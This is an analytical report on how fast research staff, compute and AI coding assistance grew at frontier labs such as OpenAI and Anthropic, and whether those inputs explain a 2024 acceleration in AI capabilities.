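### More sellers, fewer researchers

Job postings are one of the few public clues to what new staff do. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted leading labs' open roles by function, using data from early March 2026.

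| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related roles, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales was the largest category of job openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of the increase came from technical staff who help customers use AI, such as engineers who work inside a client's business. These roles rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. So a growing part of the labs' technical hiring also has little to do with building better models.

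Lindsay's *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found that research made up 36% of Google DeepMind's open roles and sales only 6%. Denain and Hutcheson attribute the small sales share to Google's existing sales force, which distributes Gemini. A DeepMind employee is therefore more likely to be a researcher than an OpenAI employee, which makes the two companies' headcounts hard to compare. DeepMind also has UK staff in product-focused roles. A union application in November 2026 covered roughly 1,000 of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED.

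The 7% and 12% probably understate research's share of actual hires. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none. Labs also seem to keep some research listings open permanently. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a tracker of the company's job board, found 749 open roles in August 2026, including one for a safety researcher that had been up for 3.2 years. A permanent listing counts once no matter how many people the company hires through it, while a sales team may post a separate listing for every city.

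It is also unclear which jobs count as research. Anthropic was hiring people to build reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice, and OpenAI had 21 open roles for work on its own chips. Building environments contributes more directly to better models than chip work does, but either job may have an engineering title.

### How fast research staff grew

Anthropic is the best case for an estimate because both of its recent totals are official. It added about 4,360 people between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If s is research's share of the 940 staff at the start and h is its share of the people added, research staff grew by a factor of

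(940s + 4,360h) / 940s

over those 21 months. Neither share is public. The table converts the result to growth per year for several assumptions, where h = 12% takes the job postings at face value and h = 30% allows for listings that lead to many hires.

| Research share at the end of 2024 | If 12% of added staff do research | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6x per year | 2.4x |
| 50% | 1.5x | 2.1x |
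| 60% | 1.5x | 2.0x |

Research staff at Anthropic therefore probably grew between 1.5x and 2.4x per year, compared with 2.7x for all staff. The two rates would be equal only if the company had kept hiring researchers in the same proportion as before, which is very unlikely given its job postings. On these assumptions, between 17% and 35% of its employees did research in September 2026.

Payroll is a poor substitute for these headcount guesses. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were 5.9 times those of a year earlier, but most of the increase came from stock awards. Headcount doesn't measure differences in pay, ability and help from AI, which may matter more than the number of people.

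### Before and after ChatGPT at two labs

OpenAI and Anthropic are best treated as one group. Anthropic didn't exist before 2021, so it has no growth rate before then, and its first staff included several people who had left OpenAI. Counting OpenAI alone would understate growth in the earlier period, because the people who moved to Anthropic would drop out of the count.

| | Combined staff | Growth per year since the previous date |
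|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 100 | |
| Early 2023 | 460 | 1.5x |
| September 2026 | 10,300 | 2.3x |

Measured in orders of magnitude, staff grew about 2.2 times as fast after early 2023 as before. Half of the later total is an estimate for OpenAI, but if the company is on course for 8,000 people by the end of 2026, the later growth rate would still be only about 2.5 times the earlier one.

Growth in OpenAI's research staff accelerated less. If 90% of OpenAI's staff did research in 2019, when the company sold almost nothing, and 70% did in early 2023, its research staff grew about 1.4x per year over that period. If the share then fell to between 17% and 35% by September 2026, the range estimated for Anthropic, research staff grew 1.6x to 1.9x per year after early 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, that is 1.4 to 2 times the earlier rate.

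This estimate relies on guesses about what share of employees do research, but its direction is fairly robust. Research staff would have grown no faster after early 2023 only if they now made up as little as about 10% of the two companies' employees. Their share of job listings is close to that, but their share of the workforce is probably higher because it includes people who joined when most hires were researchers.

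Money is a likely explanation for the speed-up, because OpenAI and Anthropic could afford far more researchers once they had raised billions of dollars. A small starting size can't explain it. Small companies usually find it easier to double their staff, since a lab of 100 needs only 100 hires and a lab of 5,000 needs 5,000, but OpenAI grew more slowly when it was small.

Much of the increase probably happened in 2023, when the two companies' combined staff grew from 460 to 1,070. That was early enough to affect the models released in 2024, although new researchers' work takes some time to reach a released model.

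### Researchers across the industry

Two labs can hire faster without the field gaining researchers. When someone leaves Google for Anthropic, the two-lab total rises by one and the industry total stays the same. There is no direct count of researchers across the whole industry to show whether their number also grew faster.

Conference submissions are the longest public record. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received about 3,200 submissions in 2017, 9,500 in 2020, 10,400 in 2022 and 21,600 in 2025. Submissions grew by an average of 1.26x per year from 2017 to 2022 and 1.27x per year from 2022 to 2025, so the growth rate barely changed. Within the earlier period, they grew 1.43x per year until 2020, then only 1.05x per year during the pandemic. Comparing the years after ChatGPT's release only with 2020 to 2022 would therefore show a large acceleration.

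AI-written papers have made this series unreliable since about 2023. Language models can draft text, write code for experiments and summarize related work, so one person can submit more papers in a year. If submissions per researcher rose 10% a year after 2022, for example, 1.27x annual growth in submissions would mean only 1.16x growth in researchers. The same problem affects counts of AI publications. Stanford HAI's AI Index put these at about 102,000 in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or growth of 1.09x per year, but that series ends just as the problem begins.

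Counting distinct authors would be better than counting papers, since a person who submits five papers is still one author. But not all authors are full-time researchers, and some may submit papers only because writing them has become easier. Author counts also miss a growing part of frontier research, because the leading labs now publish much less about how they build their models. A researcher who moves from a university to one of these labs may no longer be counted, even while doing more to advance AI than before.

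AI-written papers don't distort the number of new doctoral graduates. The AI Index reports that the share of new AI PhD graduates from US and Canadian universities who went into industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Most of this rise came before ChatGPT, and even if every graduate chose industry, the number entering it would be only 1.4 times as large. The number of graduates can't grow quickly either, because a doctorate usually takes five years or more, so most students whom ChatGPT inspired to start one won't finish before 2028.

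Companies can hire much faster than universities produce graduates, since they also recruit physicists, mathematicians and software engineers. Job postings should therefore show growth in hiring sooner than graduate numbers do. But according to the AI Index, AI-related jobs fell from 2.0% of all US postings in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT, as many technology companies cut back on hiring. These figures also include many jobs that apply AI rather than develop it, such as bank analyst positions that require machine-learning skills.

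None of these measures shows the industry's research workforce growing faster after 2022, and the least distorted ones suggest that any acceleration was modest. But they are too indirect to rule out an acceleration, especially among people who work on large language models, because researchers from other parts of machine learning could switch within months. The evidence for faster growth in research headcount is therefore limited to OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of that growth came from hiring researchers away from other employers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of both companies' job postings, which should make it easier to date future changes in the mix of hiring.

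## Adjusting headcount for researcher quality and AI assistance

A headcount gives every researcher equal weight, so it overstates the growth of research effort if new hires are less productive than existing staff or repeat each other's work. It understates growth if a lab recruits unusually good people or if AI tools do part of researchers' work.

### Effective research labor

Effective research labor is headcount adjusted for productivity. Give each researcher a weight w, where 1 is the productivity of a typical researcher at the start, and add up the weights:

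L = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Doubling L usually less than doubles progress, because researchers working at the same time often pursue the same ideas. Economists correct for this duplicated effort by raising labor to a power λ between 0 and 1, as Charles Jones did in a 1995 model of economic growth:

useful research input = L^λ

Suppose a lab grows from 100 to 300 researchers and the new ones are half as productive. Effective labor rises from 100 to 100 + 200 × 0.5 = 200, so it doubles while headcount triples. If λ is 0.5, the useful input grows only by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

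The value of λ is uncertain, but it matters less for detecting an acceleration than for explaining progress. A constant λ shrinks growth, measured in orders of magnitude, by the same proportion before and after 2022, so it can't create or remove an acceleration. By the earlier estimates, research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew about 1.4x per year before early 2023 and 1.6x to 1.9x per year afterward. With λ at 0.5, their useful input grew about 1.2x per year before and 1.3x to 1.4x after.

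A fall in average quality could remove the speed-up, but if average productivity was steady before early 2023, it would have had to drop by about 40% to 67% by September 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of a company study, junior staff fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Seniority isn't the same as talent, but a company that hires mostly experienced people probably isn't lowering its average quality that much.

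### Choosing the weights

Pay is the most obvious way to weight researchers by quality, since companies presumably pay more for people they expect to achieve more. But pay also rises when rivals bid for the same people. If every salary doubled, a pay-weighted index would show effective labor doubling even if nobody did more research. Stock awards add to this distortion because their value depends on the company's share price.

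Citations take years to accumulate and miss work that a lab keeps secret. Authorship of important papers also misses secret work, and the report on a large model may list hundreds of contributors without showing who had the decisive ideas. Past employers are easy to look up, but using them to measure quality gives a former OpenAI employee the same weight whether they led a project or joined it near the end. The number of people who have worked at a famous lab also grows automatically as those labs grow.

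Any weights should allow for very unequal output. Alfred Lotka found in 1926 that the number of scientists who publish n papers falls roughly as 1/n². By that rule, about 61 of every 100 authors publish a single paper and about six publish ten or more. Paper counts are a crude measure of value, and Lotka's data came from chemistry and physics, but a similar imbalance inside an AI lab would make its headcount a poor guide to its research output. If ten researchers out of 100 produced half of a lab's results, losing two of them would, on average, reduce output as much as losing 18 of the other 90.

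### Where the top researchers work

Public talent trackers mostly follow countries or employers, and neither kind measures the total supply. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) identified leading researchers from papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference. The share of them working in the United States fell from 59% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, while China's rose from 11% to 28%. The comparison ends just as ChatGPT appeared, and it doesn't show which companies gained researchers.

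The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's effective labor may therefore have grown faster than its headcount, partly because it gained engineers whom OpenAI lost.

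Top researchers were also changing employers before the current boom. The eight researchers whose 2017 paper introduced the Transformer had all left Google by 2023, mostly to start companies. One of them, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 when Google licensed his startup's technology.

### What higher pay bought

AI researchers were very highly paid well before ChatGPT. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax return. DeepMind's accounts for the same year show staff costs of about $345,000 per employee. By 2025, staff at OpenAI's British subsidiary cost an average of £2.3 million each. A reliable growth rate can't be calculated from these figures because they cover different companies and kinds of staff. However, an increase this large is unlikely to be only a difference in accounting.

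The bidding for researchers was most visible in the summer of 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few people in leadership roles had received offers on that scale, and that these weren't simple signing bonuses. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million before accepting one of about $250 million over four years.

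This money may have moved talent within the field rather than added to it. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that a significant part of any increase in American research spending went into higher pay, because the supply of scientists responds slowly. The supply of people who have run very large training runs probably responds even more slowly, since only a few companies offer that experience. Meta hired heavily from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals.

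A researcher who changes employers can still add to total research by gaining more computing power or a better team, though the move may also break up a good team elsewhere. Over several years, high pay should also draw in people from other fields, but in the short run it probably moved far more researchers between employers than it added to the field. Meta's offers also came more than a year after the capability speed-up of April 2024.

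### AI assistance as added labor

An AI tool that does part of a researcher's work raises effective labor without increasing headcount. The best public data come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports how much code engineers merge into the company's shared codebase. The amount per engineer per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose more steeply in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code.

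Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Code is only part of research, and more lines don't always mean more useful software. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's total output, as if they did everything that many times faster.

His simplest model, a standard one in economics called Cobb-Douglas, combines code with everything else a researcher produces. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, code output rises by a factor M, and AI doesn't help with anything else, then uplift is

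U = M^β

Kwa sets the exponent β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. At that value, a researcher who merges eight times as much code gets about 2.8 times as much done (8^0.5 ≈ 2.83).

That model assumes a particular answer to how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of ideas or analysis. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means that the two kinds of work need each other, like left and right shoes, and a high σ means that one can largely replace the other. In the general version, where g is the speed-up per hour of coding,

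U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Kwa knows M but not g or σ, so for each value of σ, he finds the g that would produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time spent coding afterward | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code can't replace other work, researchers will produce eight times as much only if coding has become extremely fast, which frees most of their time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects balance almost perfectly by coincidence. When β is 0.5, σ has almost no effect if M is near e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's figure was 8.

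AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimates fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. His overall guess is about 2.5x.

### The disagreement within METR

Kwa says the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree. The easiest objection to test is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's 8x increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce it to 4.4x and put uplift at 1.8x to 2.1x. Kwa replies that AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, so longer code can't explain most of the later rise to 8x.

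Adjusting for low-value code is harder. People now build tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa's models assume that researchers divide their time in the way best for research, but researchers may write extra code because directing an AI is fun. Anthropic's count also includes people who build products, whose code may do nothing to improve models.

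Nate Rush, also at METR, agrees that an individual researcher could plausibly get twice as much done but objects to relying so heavily on one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6x.

*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) reaches a similar number by a different method. Its measure is how much faster an engineer would have to work to be as happy without AI tools as with them. The guess for OpenAI and Anthropic is 1.6x in early April 2026, up from 1.4x in January. This covers only engineering, so uplift across all research would be lower. It is a good measure because it doesn't credit AI with the full time saved on tasks that people took up only because they had become easy.

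Surveys of Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 research employees estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Kwa's 2.5x is better supported than the survey's 4x, but Rush's objections are strong enough that 1.5x to 2.5x is a safer range for mid-2026.

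### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI research also needs computing power for experiments, so doubling the speed of every researcher doesn't double the pace of progress. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

research speed = (labor speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

By this formula, with compute held fixed, an uplift of 1.6x makes research 1.3 times as fast, 2.5x makes it about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5x. Kwa's estimate can therefore be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

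Estimates of the productivity uplift needed to double overall AI progress, which also depends on the growth of training runs, vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests about 5x. Anthropic has said that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observes, which would be about 40x if it is referring to its staff's own estimate of 4x. Redwood Research is very skeptical of a figure that high and calls for credible measurements of uplift inside the labs.

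Speeding up researchers may help more than hiring the same amount of extra labor, because it doesn't add people who could duplicate each other's work. With λ at 0.5, a lab would need 6.25 times as many equally good researchers to match a 2.5x uplift. Research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic grew roughly 5x to 10x between early 2023 and September 2026. If Kwa is right, AI assistance has added about as much to Anthropic's useful research input as several years of very fast hiring.

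### The later code figures

Anthropic's code output has since risen far above 8x. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) reports a 45-fold increase and says Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) traces the 90% figure to Anthropic's filing for its share sale.

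Kwa's method stops working at this level. It gives an uplift of 45^0.5, or 6.7x, but the result now depends heavily on σ because 45 is so far from 7.4. The same equations give 3.7x if σ is 0.5 and 9.6x if it is 1.5. An uplift of 6.7x would also make research almost three times as fast even with no extra compute. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR later put the improvement in Anthropic's pace at only about 2x. Much of the newest code probably adds little to research.

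A company study offers better evidence that AI caused at least some of the increase. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. According to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), the main comparison was between 192 engineers who had adopted coding agents and 74 who hadn't yet. The analysis adjusts for lasting differences between people and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Colleagues deleted or reversed AI-written code within 90 days about as often as human-written code, which is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality.

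But engineers chose when to start using the agents, and one who started at the beginning of a big coding project would have written more code anyway. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, notes that the researchers list this as a limitation.

The study's count of agent hours is a poor measure of added labor. By August 2026, agents taking instructions directly from employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and 19 in the research organization. But these agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If the count includes that waiting, removing it lowers the research ratio from 19 to about four. Even then, an hour of an agent's work may not be worth an hour of a researcher's.

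### When AI help could first have mattered

The next table applies Kwa's simple formula to Anthropic's quarterly code figures, then Greenblatt's formula with compute held fixed. It doesn't adjust for longer or less useful code, so the results are probably too high.

| Period | Code per person | Researcher uplift | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2024 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
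| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.6x |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8x | 2.8x | 1.8x |

Measures of code output can miss other kinds of help, such as finding errors or explaining unfamiliar code. Anthropic's 2025 staff survey covers these too. Employees reported using Claude in 60% of their work and a 50% productivity gain. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the survey, puts the figures a year earlier at 28% and 20%. Even if that 20% gain was accurate, it would have made research only about 1.1 times as fast in 2024. The 20% may well have been too high, since developers in METR's early 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

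AI assistance therefore came too late to explain the speed-up of April 2024. The models released that spring came from earlier research, and Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code stayed in the low single digits until February 2025. The effect could not have been substantial before late 2025. Even in February 2026, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, by a measure that relies on Claude's own ratings. IT之家 reports that this share had reached about 26% by August.

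## Whether faster input growth explains the 2024 acceleration

Only some inputs to AI development grew faster after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The table gives each input's annual growth factor.

| Input | Before ChatGPT | After | Faster growth? | Quality of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4.5x | 4x | No | Fair, but depends on a rough estimate for GPT-4 |
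| Computing power of AI chips sold | About 2.3x | 6x in 2023, then 2.5x | Yes, in 2023 | Good since 2022, thin before |
| Installed computing power | About 2.3x | 3.1x in 2023 and 2024, 2.8x in 2025 | Yes, from 2023 | Fair, calculated from Nvidia's sales |
| Leading labs' computing power | 3x to 4x | About 4x | No clear sign | Poor before the end of 2023 |
| Capital spending by Google and Microsoft | 1.2x | 1.5x | Yes, mostly from 2024 | Good, but includes spending unrelated to AI |
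| Private investment in AI | 1.31x | 1.36x | Not by 2025 | Fair, but a boom and a slump hide the trend |
| Research staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.4x | 1.6x to 1.9x | Probably, in 2023 | Poor, because the labs don't publish the research share |

(The 2.3x for chips is the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power since 2019, which is probably a little too high for the years before ChatGPT.)

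The early figure for the labs covers only OpenAI's research and training. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) took the company's spending from its tax returns and Epoch AI's data, then converted it into computing operations by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how heavily they were used. The estimates for 2018 to 2025 lie close to a straight line on a log scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, puts the growth they found at 3x to 4x per year. The estimates are too rough to rule out a moderate change in the growth rate, but they don't suggest that OpenAI's research compute grew much faster after ChatGPT's release.

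### How much growth the speed-up requires

Suppose that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the gain from better algorithms A:

ECI = a + k × log₁₀(C × A)

For any value of k, a slope 1.85 times as steep requires effective compute to grow by 1.85 times as many orders of magnitude per year. Without better algorithms, the growth of training compute would have to rise from 5x to about 20x per year.

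Algorithmic progress makes the requirement harder to meet. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 each year, effective compute was growing 15x per year before the break and must grow 15^1.85, or about 150x, per year after it. If algorithms still contribute only 3x, training compute must grow about 50x per year.

| Capability speed-up | Compute growth needed without better algorithms | Compute growth needed if algorithms add 3x |
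|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (bottom of Epoch's interval) | 8x per year | 11x per year |
| 1.85x (central estimate) | 20x | 50x |
| 3.1x (top of the interval) | 150x | 1,500x |

The 3x figure for algorithms is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5x from time-horizon data, with an interval from roughly 2x to 37x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a central estimate of 6x, which would raise the compute requirement to 90x per year, though the 6x may already include some of the faster progress after the break.

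A second method needs no estimate of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone* measured the return on compute directly in three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four sizes that share training methods, so the differences in score within it come mostly from compute. On the ECI's scale, ten times as much compute added about 9 points (7 to 11, depending on the generation). The frontier's rate of improvement rose by about 7 points a year in 2024. To produce that increase, training compute would have had to grow about 30x per year (22x to 60x) instead of 5x.

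No measured input grew nearly fast enough to explain the 2024 acceleration. The fastest growth in the table, chip sales in 2023, reached only 6x and stayed at that rate for less than a year.

However, the formula includes only training compute, not the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. It also leaves out experiments. Running more of them on extra chips could raise A even if C grew no faster.

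### Which inputs sped up in time

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released record-setting models between April and June 2024. Faster input growth could have affected these models only if it began in 2023 or very early in 2024, because a lab needs several months to train a model and prepare it for release.

Chip sales barely meet that condition. They jumped in the second quarter of 2023, and buyers typically took another one or two quarters to put chips into use. At the end of 2023, the installed stock of Nvidia chips was about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a third more than the roughly 1.2 million it would have reached at the old growth rate. Judging by the Llama results, labs would have gained only about one ECI point by putting all of that extra compute into larger training runs. By the end of 2024, the stock was about 80% above the old trend, and the surge had had more time to affect the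 reasoning models released that autumn and winter.

Hiring at OpenAI and Anthropic and funding for generative AI companies also jumped in 2023, early enough to have contributed to the 2024 acceleration. But much of the funding's effect would have come through buying chips and hiring staff, so it overlaps with the growth in compute and headcount.

The other increases came later. Total capital spending rose only in 2024, the biggest new data centers opened after that, and AI tools had little effect on research before late 2025.

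The date of the break is uncertain as well. Epoch's 90% interval starts in March 2023, when the surge in chip sales had barely begun. If the break came that early, none of the faster-growing inputs could have caused it. A break in September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, would have left more than a year for the chips to have an effect.

### Better methods with steady inputs

If inputs kept growing at their old rate, labs may have found a way to get more from them. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that gain by calculating how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, used it to find the compute that matched o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

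On GPQA Diamond, the answer was about 9x. Other tests and other OpenAI reasoning models gave around 10x, as did a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although estimates for the Claude models ranged from 1x to 100x. Epoch thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

To produce the speed-up, effective compute had to grow 150x per year instead of 15x, so a single 10x gain is enough to explain only one year of it. Because the faster pace has lasted more than two years, labs had to find a similar gain every year, either by extending reasoning training or by improving something else.

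The Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a cleaner comparison because it published more about its training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, took 4.0 × 10²⁴, about 18% more. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, which is more than a year of progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. The true gain from reasoning training may be larger, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on the output of an earlier reasoning model. R1 also scored about 13 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the training compute.

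The same pattern appears over a longer period at OpenAI. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, scored 104.6. GPT-4 used about 68 times as much training compute and scored 21 points higher, a gain of about 12 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-5 then scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 with only about three times the compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is nearly 50 points per tenfold increase. (Both figures include gains from better algorithms, which is why they exceed the return measured in the Llama models.)

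These numbers are rough. InstructGPT's score could be anywhere from 80 to 112, and GPT-5's compute could be up to three times the central estimate. If both errors were as large as possible and narrowed the gap, the two rates would be about equal, at 25 points per tenfold increase in compute. Smaller errors would leave a clear rise in the return on compute.

There are two good objections to attributing the acceleration entirely to reasoning training. First, part of the gain comes from longer thinking, which uses compute that these estimates don't count. In the Claude comparison, Epoch AI found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally, and that extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times as long. Second, Epoch AI notes that labs introduced heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within a few months of each other, so we can't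 tell from the date of the break which of them mattered most.

### More chips for experiments

Reasoning training had to come from somewhere, and the chips bought in 2023 could have paid for the experiments behind it. The growth model in Whitfill and colleagues' paper describes how this could work, although they don't apply it to the 2023 surge. It starts with two equations. METR's time horizon Y depends on effective compute:

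Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find, so the same experiments produce a smaller percentage improvement once algorithms are already good. Algorithms can then improve at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run, their growth in orders of magnitude settles at λ/β times the growth of E. If F is a power law with exponent γ, then

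growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

where every growth rate is in orders of magnitude per year. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to that rate.

The power law was tested on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods were nearly the same and only the amount of compute changed. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizons within families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The exponent γ was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattens slightly for the largest models, so returns may be diminishing.

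By the same formula, the 2023 surge would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast. Assume that λ/β is about 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, and that training compute grew a steady 5x per year (0.70 orders of magnitude) while growth in experimental compute rose from 2.3x (0.36) to 4x (0.60). The sum in brackets then rises from 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.36 = 1.04 to 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 1.27.

That is below even the 1.3x lower bound of Epoch's interval, and the assumptions behind it are generous, since OpenAI's research compute was probably already growing faster than 2.3x per year before 2023. Experimental compute would have had to grow about 20x per year to produce a speed-up of 1.85x.

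However, the average return on experiments may be misleading when applied to a single discovery. A lab with a few thousand spare chips might try an idea it would otherwise have put off, and that idea might be worth far more than an ordinary experiment. DeepSeek's success shows that reasoning training could be copied with modest computing power, but it doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used on failed attempts before o1.

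### What slower compute growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues built their model to forecast what happens if compute growth slows. By METR's original estimate, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, if compute growth halved from 3.5x to 1.9x per year, time horizons would double every 14 months.

Their main projection uses OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, which imply that its compute will keep growing at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then slow. Models would then reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the time horizon is measured at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. Diminishing returns would make the delays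 longer.

The model assumes that experimental compute, rather than research labor, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a scenario in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Adding human researchers changes little. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x per year while compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

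The 2024 acceleration is a serious problem for the model, under which steady compute growth should produce steady progress. METR's estimates from early 2026 show time horizons doubling about every four months for AI models released in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* points out that companies achieved this extra progress without increasing their compute faster, which suggests that capabilities depend less on compute than the model implies. A compute slowdown might then slow progress less than the forecast suggests, at least while labs keep finding methods as productive as reasoning training.

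### A temporary gain from a low base

The same post predicts that the faster pace will end. It argues that labs scaled up reinforcement learning very quickly because they started with so little, and that they can't repeat this once it takes up a large share of their compute. The next table shows how the compute needed for a tenfold increase depends on the starting point.

| Reinforcement learning compute, as a share of pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Growth in total training compute |
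|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09x |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8x |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5x |

A lab in the top row of the table can do ten times as much reinforcement learning with 9% more compute. By late 2025 the two kinds of training were becoming comparable in cost, so labs were moving toward the bottom row, where the same tenfold increase takes more than a year's growth in training compute.

The post, written in early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Even after a slowdown, two years of the faster trend would leave time horizons about ten times as long as under the old trend. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* argues that better practice tasks are unlikely to push progress much above the current trend. It responds to the more optimistic view that past scale-ups relied on poor tasks and that better ones would cause a large jump in capabilities.

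Capability scores show no slowdown so far. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data through the summer of 2026, predicts an ECI of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, the top of that range. METR's data are less clear. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the time horizon for 80% success seemed to return to its old growth rate after OpenAI's o3, in April 2025. The post's author replied that the horizon for 50% success showed no such slowdown and wanted to wait for more models.

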